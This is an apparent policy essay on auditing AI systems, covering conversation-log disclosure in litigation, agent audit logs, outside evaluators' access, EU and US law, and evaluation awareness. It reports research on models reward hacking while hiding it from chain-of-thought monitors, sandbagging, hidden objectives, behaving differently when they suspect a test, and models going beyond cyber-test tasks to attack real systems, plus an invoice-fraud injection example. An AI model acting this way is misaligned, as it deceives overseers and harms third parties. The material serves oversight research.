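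The publishers first needed OpenAI to keep its conversation logs, because the company normally deletes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode choices that users with no part in the lawsuit had made about their own data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

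The publishers then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. Wang rejected this in November and ordered the company to produce the full sample after removing information that identified users. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in January 2026.

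OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. That supports OpenAI's complaint that the publishers would receive a huge amount of private material for a small amount of evidence. But it also explains why the publishers needed a large sample, since 200,000 conversations would have contained only about 20 relevant ones. An auditor looking for any rare behaviour faces the same problem. Wang also found that conversations without copied text could be relevant, because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

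The court relied on three protections for users. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained. These protections are substantial, but removing names from free text does not reliably conceal identities. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer may still be recognisable.

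OpenAI's alternative had a different weakness, because a company under examination that chooses the search terms may miss close paraphrases, and the other side can't tell what the search left out. For most audits, it would be better to let the auditor write the queries, run them on the developer's computers, and take away counts and a few redacted examples. That would suit a regulator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice, but it would work less well for litigants, whose lawyers need to show a court the conversations themselves.

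A health record log can leave out sensitive details more easily than a chatbot's log can. An entry can record that a nurse changed a medication list without containing the list, but a chatbot's log is of little use without the conversation. Health vendors use links to earlier versions of a record, and AI developers could similarly link log entries to sensitive text kept in a separate store with stricter access. An auditor could then study the pattern of events and ask for the text only where the pattern looked suspicious.

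### A log entry for an AI agent

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text, so its log has to combine both kinds of record. Suppose a company uses an agent to process suppliers' invoices. A criminal, posing as a supplier, emails the agent a new bank account number. The agent updates the payment system, and the company's next payment goes to the criminal. A useful entry for the change might contain these fields:

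| Field | Invented value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Entry 418 in task 7731 | Is part of the sequence missing? |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:15:02 | What happened just before and after? |
| System | Model version and version of the company's instructions | Is this the system that evaluators tested? |
| Authority | Standing permission from the head of accounts | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
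| Input | Link to an email that arrived at 09:14 | What information did it have? |
| Action | Changed a supplier's bank account | What did it do? |
| Before and after | Links to the old and new account numbers | Can staff reverse the change? |
| Approval | Not required for this action | Did a person check it? |
| Result | Payment system accepted the change | Did the action take effect? |
| Reasoning | Link to what the model wrote before acting | What reason did it give? |
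| Hash | Calculated from this entry and the previous one | Has anyone altered the log? |

An investigator could learn from this entry that the agent acted within a minute of receiving the email, and that the company had not required anyone to approve such changes. A search for similar entries would show whether other suppliers' accounts had changed in the same way. The system version field would show whether the problem began with an update.

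The entry would not show whether the agent would have resisted a slightly different email. To find that out, someone would have to rerun the same version with altered inputs, which requires access to the model as well as its log. The entry would also miss effects outside the tools the company monitors. If the agent wrote and ran a program that contacted another service, the log might show only that it ran a program. ONC's exclusion of copying through Windows leaves a similar gap in health record audit logs.

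Software outside an AI agent's control should write the agent's log. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit files there, including a record of its own mistakes. ONC's rule that health record software must not be able to change audit log entries is therefore at least as important for AI agents.

The EU's logging duty probably would not cover this agent, because paying invoices is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The company would still have good reasons to keep such a log, but no authority could use Article 21 to demand it.

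### When a model's written reasoning is unreliable

The reasoning field seems the most attractive because it could explain why an agent acted. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or use a tool. Health record logs have no equivalent, since nurses do not have to write down every thought before changing a prescription. If the invoice agent had written that the email looked suspicious but that checking would take too long, an investigator would learn something that a list of actions could not show.

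But the text is not a direct record of how the model reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete while omitting something that affected the answer.

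Training can make the omissions worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often catch the cheating by reading the first one's reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model eventually learned to cheat without writing about it.

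A developer could cause the same problem by accident. If a penalty meant only for the shortcuts a model takes also applies to the model's written reasoning, the model might mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

An outside auditor who had only the reasoning logs would see fewer admissions and might conclude that the model had become more honest. The auditor therefore needs a separate record of the model's actions to compare with its reasoning. Developers should also disclose whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning, even by mistake, because nobody can tell this from a single log.

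Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying the model. Summarizing is another step where information can be lost, so an auditor should ask for the original text. The auditor should treat an admission of misconduct in that text as much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

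## Giving outside evaluators access to AI models

Someone has to run an AI model to learn what it would do in situations its logs don't cover. Developers still mostly decide who may run which version and for how long, although the European Union's regulator gained the legal power to demand access in August 2026.

### How outsiders reach a model now

| Route | Who decides | Depth | How long | What evaluators may publish |
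|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The developer, through its terms of use | Black-box, with safeguards on | Until the developer retires the model or closes the account | Mostly what they like |
| Government institutes | The developer and the government, by agreement | Can include versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Often days or weeks before release, sometimes again afterwards | Depends on agreements that are mostly confidential |
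| Contracted evaluators | The developer, by contract | Varies, and sometimes includes the model's original reasoning | Usually weeks | Depends on the contract, which may let the developer review the text |
| Researcher programmes | The developer, from applications | Usually the public API, with free credits | Until the credits run out or expire | Mostly what they like |

Anyone with an account can use a public API, so other researchers can repeat a test that relied on one. But researchers can only test the model with the developer's safeguards in place. The developer may also close an account whose requests look like misuse, even when the researcher is testing for that misuse. Researcher programmes lower the cost of this work but usually do not give deeper access.

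The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models before and after release. It studied more than 30 of the most capable ("frontier") systems in about two years. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The May agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

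The American centre has since become harder to rely on. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for these tests in August. A month later it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders could not judge whether the tests were demanding.

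Developers also contract private evaluators. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic included the report in the model's system card. Other evaluators publish on their own sites. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the OpenAI model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges in a hacking test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

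Readers of outside evaluations rarely learn the terms of the evaluators' access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. An approval clause may protect only trade secrets, but readers can't tell whether it also kept out an unwelcome finding.

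Apollo Research, another evaluator, wants to go further and place outside staff inside the developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators test specific safety claims, such as that the company's monitors watch every internal use of its AI agents and that they would detect an agent running in a "rogue internal deployment". Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see how a company uses models that it has not released, which a test of the public product can't reveal. But the evaluator would depend on the company for workspace as well as data, so the contract would need to firmly protect its independence.

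Private auditing is about to grow. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the AI safety accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who sees very little.

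### Twelve break-ins with the safeguards off

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows what an evaluator can do with special access. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest of these so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

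Constantin reports that between 10 and 13 November the institute ran an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

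In April, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed an easier range in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. That range simulated a small, weakly defended network and contained a planted route.

An ordinary customer could not have run this test. The public version of the model would probably have refused much of the work, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. AISI removed the safeguards to measure the ability itself, which is close to what a criminal would have after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat takes a separate test with them on. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

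AISI also needed enough capacity to do more than one run at a time. The fastest of the twelve runs took 5.3 hours and half took at least 15.4 hours, so together they lasted at least 124 hours. The testing window was four days, or 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped. A developer could have prevented this with a low usage limit while still claiming to have given full access.

AISI disclosed limits to the results. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching the network, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection. Thesis9 also quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since further effort might get the models to do more.

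OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top tier, in the system card it published on 17 November. AISI's results supported that rating. The institute published them on 1 December, two weeks after the launch, so customers who wanted an independent view had to wait. More importantly, OpenAI had agreed to the test, and a developer that expected a damaging result might refuse.

Removing safeguards also creates risks for people outside the test. In an earlier AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since changed this practice and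 kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests. An auditor who asks for an unprotected model has to be able to contain it, so developers have a legitimate reason to vet applicants.

### Which laws compel access

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal power to require access. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when that information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

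The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but this wording seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

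Article 92 gives no access to researchers whom the Commission has not appointed. It also leaves the form of access open, so the AI Office would have to settle with each provider which version to test, how many requests it may send and whether the safeguards stay on. A reluctant provider could slow those discussions.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific but voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, its safety chapter makes several promises about external evaluators:

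- **Before release.** Signatories will have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed. They may also go ahead without one if an early search, for instance a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.
- **Depth and time.** Evaluation teams should get suitable access, which can include internal signals and the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code treats 20 business days as a sign of enough time for most evaluations.
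- **After release.** Signatories will give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- **Publication.** Signatories will not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on disclosure. They may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The last two promises go well beyond what most researchers have had. But signatories choose the evaluators and judge what is "adequate", and they have less reason to search hard for evaluators because the Code makes an exception if the search fails. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

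US states have so far focused on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

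| Law or arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Does it compel access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | In force | Yes, for the AI Office and experts the Commission appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No, but signatories promise it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | A bill, introduced in 2025 | It would require yearly outside audits |
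| CAISI agreements and White House accord | Voluntary | No |

California's SB 1047, a stronger rule that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits from 2026 and given auditors the unredacted documents they needed. But the audits would have checked whether developers were complying with the law, so auditors might have spent more time reading documents than testing models.

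### What black-box testing misses

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may learn little about the rest. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, and so can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter that someone could later remove. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanation may be wrong.

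Access to the weights makes other methods possible. An auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would change the output. A program can then use the gradients to search for an input that produces a harmful answer. The auditor can also look for internal signals linked to deception, or train the model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

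Their paper argued mainly from what the methods can do. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared levels of access more directly. The researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams that did not know the aim then had three days to investigate. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

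Four teams are too few to quantify the benefit. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some of the successful teams relied heavily on searching the data, so an auditor might gain as much from the data as from the weights. Researchers had also planted the aim, and a problem that arises naturally may be harder to recognise. Still, the result fits the earlier case in which researchers used patient data to expose a health algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients.

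Preparing for an outside review can also help a developer find incidents it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

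Uneven access makes models hard to compare. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The evaluators could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Evaluators in that position may record more doubts or bad intentions in the models whose reasoning they can read, which would penalize the company for disclosing more.

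### Protecting the weights, the tests and the researcher

Developers reasonably fear that deeper access will lead to stolen weights. One answer is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets outsiders perform only specified operations. The developer can then offer access in tiers. Anyone might use the public API, vetted researchers might also see token probabilities and train the model further, and accredited auditors might study the model's internal signals.

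Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could send their analysis programs to the developer's computers and receive the results without holding the weights. Limiting the volume of results would slow any theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so an auditor who could export one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to copy it. But a valuable design secret could fit on a single page, so developers would still need confidentiality agreements.

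A secure enclave protects both sides. It is an area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the machine's operator. An evaluation inside one would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. Both sides check it.
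3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, so the developer can't prepare for the questions as eClinicalWorks prepared for sixteen drug codes. The attestation can include a hash of the weights, but that proves only which file the enclave tested. To show that customers use the same file, the developer would have to produce a matching attestation from the computers that serve them. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, especially when they had physical access to the hardware, and the developer may well own it.

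Independent researchers need a different kind of protection, because a developer's terms may forbid the behaviour they have to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for such work. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours of this kind, provided that the researcher follows established good practice. Without that condition, a criminal could describe an attack as research. The condition also requires someone other than the developer to decide what good practice is.

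Brundage and colleagues make the fullest proposal for professional audits. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. Their four AI Assurance Levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it offers | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended now for frontier AI in general |
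| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader look at the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would stop a company from presenting a few days of API testing as a full audit. On this scale, even a good audit today can't rule out that the company deceived the auditor. The proposal also addresses the conflict of interest that weakened health software testing, in which vendors chose and paid their testers. It would limit moves between auditors and developers, create a body to oversee auditors, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. But it does not specify who should pay for audits. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and their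 field would grow if policymakers adopted the plan, although that does not make the analysis wrong.

### What a standard evaluation hook would specify

For each new evaluation, the evaluator and developer now make technical arrangements that others have probably already made. A standard evaluation hook would remove the need to repeat this work. The table gives a possible specification, with invented settings for a test of hacking ability.

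| Item | Example setting | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | A connection reserved for evaluators, with logins the auditor controls | To start a test without a new agreement each time |
| Model version | Fixed release candidate, identified by a hash of its weights | To know that the model did not change halfway through |
| Instructions | The developer's hidden instructions disclosed, and removable | To separate the model's behaviour from the product's |
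| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, with 50 attempts at each task | To repeat the test and estimate how often something happens |
| Safeguards | Filters off, and a version without training to refuse | To measure ability separately from protection |
| Tools | Command line inside a sealed network, without internet | To test actions safely |
| Token probabilities | A score for any text the auditor submits | To study rare answers |
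| Reasoning | The original text, not a summary | To look for signs of cheating or suspicion |
| Capacity | 50 runs at once, for 20 business days | To finish long tasks |
| Results | Full transcripts, including errors and refusals, in a common format | To let another auditor check the scores |

"Safeguards off" needs a careful definition because a developer may filter requests, filter answers, suspend suspicious users and train the model to refuse. An auditor should be able to turn each of these safeguards on and off separately. If the model still refuses a request with both filters off, the refusal probably comes from its training.

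Sampling settings matter because models give different answers to the same question. One setting, temperature, controls how much the answers vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Auditors can need fewer attempts if they can see token probabilities. A model produces text one token, or short piece, at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The auditor can submit the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to find how likely the model is to give it. An answer made of three tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of one in 1,000. This method covers only that exact wording, so the auditor would still need ordinary sampling to find answers nobody had thought of.

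The version field guards against evaluators testing a different version of a model from the one released to the public, which has already happened. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on models' answers. Meta had customised that version for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. Meta had labelled it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

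Much of the software an auditor needs is already openly available. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. An auditor supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method. Inspect sends the tasks to the model through an adapter for each provider, runs any tools in an isolated environment, and records the messages, settings and scores in a structured log. Another auditor can rerun the same test on a different company's model by changing little more than the model's name. In June 2026, AISI published more of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

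Inspect can request token probabilities, but it can't make a developer return them. It also can't turn off a filter on the developer's computers or prove which model answered. Evaluators therefore have a counterpart to Inferno, the open program that tests health record interfaces, but not to the rule that requires vendors to build those interfaces. Developers would have to do most of the remaining work, and some of it should be easy, since they already run versions of their models with fewer safeguards for their own tests and for institutes such as AISI.

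### When a model suspects a test

AI models can notice on their own that a situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, AISI staff warned that models may become harder to audit. That December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

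The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) states that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. It also states that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and neither proves that it changed its behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 also considers this in 96% of real tasks, its doing so is no evidence that a test is under way. Anthropic looked for a stronger link in the model's internal signals. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the signals tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices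 became better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the test results.

A hypothetical example shows how large the correction might be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it treats as real and 1% of the cases it treats as possible tests. If it treats 96% of an auditor's cases as possible tests, the auditor will see misbehaviour in about 1.2% of them. If it treated every case in real use as real, the rate there would be 5%, more than four times as high. Actual rates are difficult to measure because auditors can't easily observe a model in cases it treats as unobserved.

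Access to a model's internals is a partial solution. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. An auditor limited to a public API can't run that experiment. Reading a model's original reasoning also helps. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, comes from this reasoning. It recommends that developers keep the reasoning readable.

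A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so a pass is weak evidence, but bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. After the incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

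Models suspect a test less often when it is more realistic. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, basing it on Anthropic's open-source tool Petri. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this environment than in Petri. Newer models may learn to recognize this environment as a test too, so evaluators will have to keep changing it.

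A standard hook could make the problem worse if every auditor used the same instructions, file names and simulated company, because models would come across them in training data. But a model does not need to see most of what the hook standardises, such as the endpoint, version hash, capacity and results format. The standard can specify these and leave the auditor free to write the tasks, build the test environment and keep both secret until the test is over.

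## What carries over to AI and what does not

Hospitals were using FHIR before ONC required it, and AI developers and auditors could likewise agree on an evaluation hook without a law. Whether a law should require developers to provide one depends partly on how similar they are to health record vendors.

| | Health records | AI systems, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to comply | Hospitals without certified software lose Medicare money | Fines in the EU, mostly voluntary promises elsewhere |
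| Standard | FHIR, widely used before the mandate | Open test software, but no agreed interface on the developer's side |
| Who wants access | Patients, hospitals and other software companies | Governments, evaluators, researchers and some customers |
| What access exposes | Patients' data | The developer's product, and sometimes users' conversations |
| How companies can game a test | Prepare for a published script, or submit a special version | The same, and the model may recognise the test |
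| Who vets the requester | Patients, hospitals and network intermediaries | Usually the developer |
| Who enforces | ONC and OIG, with no fines announced for information blocking | The EU's AI Office, and US states for their disclosure laws |

The lessons about testing carry over almost unchanged. Like health record vendors, AI developers can prepare for known questions, pay their own testers and submit a special version, as Meta did with a public ranking. The same remedies apply. The examiner should choose the questions on the day of the test and keep a copy of the tested version, and the company should not choose the examiner.

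*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that nearly 75% of them took an internal approach, and that limited access to data and model parameters was a recurring constraint. It contrasts this limited access with the full access that auditors or regulators get in IT and medical device auditing, and argues that concerns about intellectual property have not kept auditors out of other industries.

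Medical device audits are a fair answer to a developer who calls any outside access unthinkable. But these auditors mostly inspect a manufacturer's procedures, records and handling of complaints, so their work is a better precedent for inspecting an AI company than for running open-ended tests on its models.

### A customer's data and a developer's product

A hospital that wants its patients' records pays the vendor, has a right to the records, and can complain if the vendor doesn't provide them. An AI auditor usually pays the developer little or nothing, has no existing right to the model, and may publish findings that reduce the developer's sales.

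Patients notice when a health record is missing, and they file most of the complaints about information blocking. An AI mandate would lack a similarly large group of people who notice violations, because hardly any member of the public would know that a developer had turned an auditor away.

The ban on information blocking also protects companies that vendors would rather keep out, which weakens the contrast. Real Time won its injunction against PointClickCare even though the two had competed for a contract. AI customers also want some kinds of access for themselves. If a company's invoice agent pays a criminal, the company needs the agent's logs as much as a hospital needs its patients' records.

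A duty to give customers full logs of their own use, in a format they can pass to an auditor, would follow the health precedent closely. But governments and researchers want tests for hacking ability or deception more than customers do, so the law would have to give those groups a right of access that doesn't depend on buying the product.

### Stable data and changing models

A haemoglobin A1c result means the same thing this year as it did ten years ago, so one code can identify it everywhere. AI tests go out of date much faster, as AISI's simulated networks did in 2026. FHIR took eight years to go from first draft to binding rule, and an AI standard that took as long might describe systems no longer in use.

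A standard can specify how auditors connect to an AI system while leaving the tests free to change. Whatever they are testing for, auditors will need to know which version of the system they tested, what they sent it and what it returned. ONC similarly adds items to its list of health data each year without replacing the method for requesting them.

Many AI developers have, without being required to, adopted the request format that OpenAI introduced for its own API, because this lets customers switch models with few changes to their software. Developers have not converged on a common format for the functions that mainly interest auditors, such as turning off one safeguard at a time. Agents that work for days or in teams may also fit poorly into a format designed for one question and one answer. A minimal standard is therefore feasible now, but a detailed one would probably need frequent revision.

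### Weights and dangerous abilities

A leaked medical record can seriously harm the patient and perhaps relatives. Stolen model weights could harm people who have never dealt with the developer, since the thief can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can recall. Testing can also be dangerous, as AISI found when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people. AI developers will therefore more often have good security reasons to refuse access than PointClickCare did.

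This is the most important difference between the two fields. It rules out copying ONC's position that apps chosen by patients generally don't need vetting. It doesn't justify refusing auditors all access, because many audits can run on the developer's own computers without accessing the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and it treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to work out how much more access to allow.

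Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1% of answers to a certain kind of request. An auditor with black-box access sends 300 such requests, chosen at random. If none of the answers is dangerous, that is good evidence for the claim, because the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the true rate were 1% or more.

If the developer instead claims that no wording can defeat its safeguards, 300 clean answers prove very little. The auditor would have good reason to ask for access to the model's gradients, which it could use to search for such a wording. Under this approach, a developer that makes stronger claims has to accept deeper tests.

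### Replacing Medicare's money

Medicare's payments and penalties reached nearly every hospital, and through the hospitals nearly every vendor. No single buyer has that position in AI.

Public procurement is the closest substitute. A government could refuse to buy from developers that obstruct auditors. The developer would lose the sale, whereas decertifying a health record vendor mainly hurts the hospitals that use its software. In the United States, the False Claims Act could also apply if a developer falsely certified that it cooperated with auditors and billed a federal agency. An employee could report the false certification, as whistleblowers did with record vendors.

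A procurement condition has limits, since a developer with enough private customers can give up government sales. The developer could also offer the government a separate version and keep auditors away from everything else, unless the condition covered all its models. And an agency that relied on one model might be as reluctant to drop it as ONC was to decertify a large vendor.

Insurers could require an audit before covering a company against its AI agent's mistakes. This might work for common losses, such as misdirected payments, because insurers can learn from past claims how much audits reduce those losses. It is less promising for rare disasters, where there are few past claims and the damage could far exceed the policy's limit.

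Control over market access is probably regulators' strongest lever. Since 2019, Canada has required manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices to pass an audit that several countries' regulators recognise. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A developer that withholds a product from the EU gives up a market of about 450 million people.

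AI regulation does not need a payment programme, but it will be harder to start without one. Hospitals received federal money, which they had good reason to welcome, years before the more intrusive duties arrived. An AI mandate would begin with the threat of lost sales or fines, giving developers strong reasons to oppose it.

### Researchers and platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already tried to give critics access to companies that would gain little from granting it. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these companies to provide data to researchers who study the risks these services create.

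Before the Digital Services Act, independent researchers either worked in a legal grey zone, where a platform might retaliate, or depended on close cooperation with the platform, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Many AI researchers are in that position now. Platforms also withdrew access they had offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

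Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data on a platform, and researchers apply to the platform itself for access. In the first year they faced stalled requests, inconsistent application forms and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

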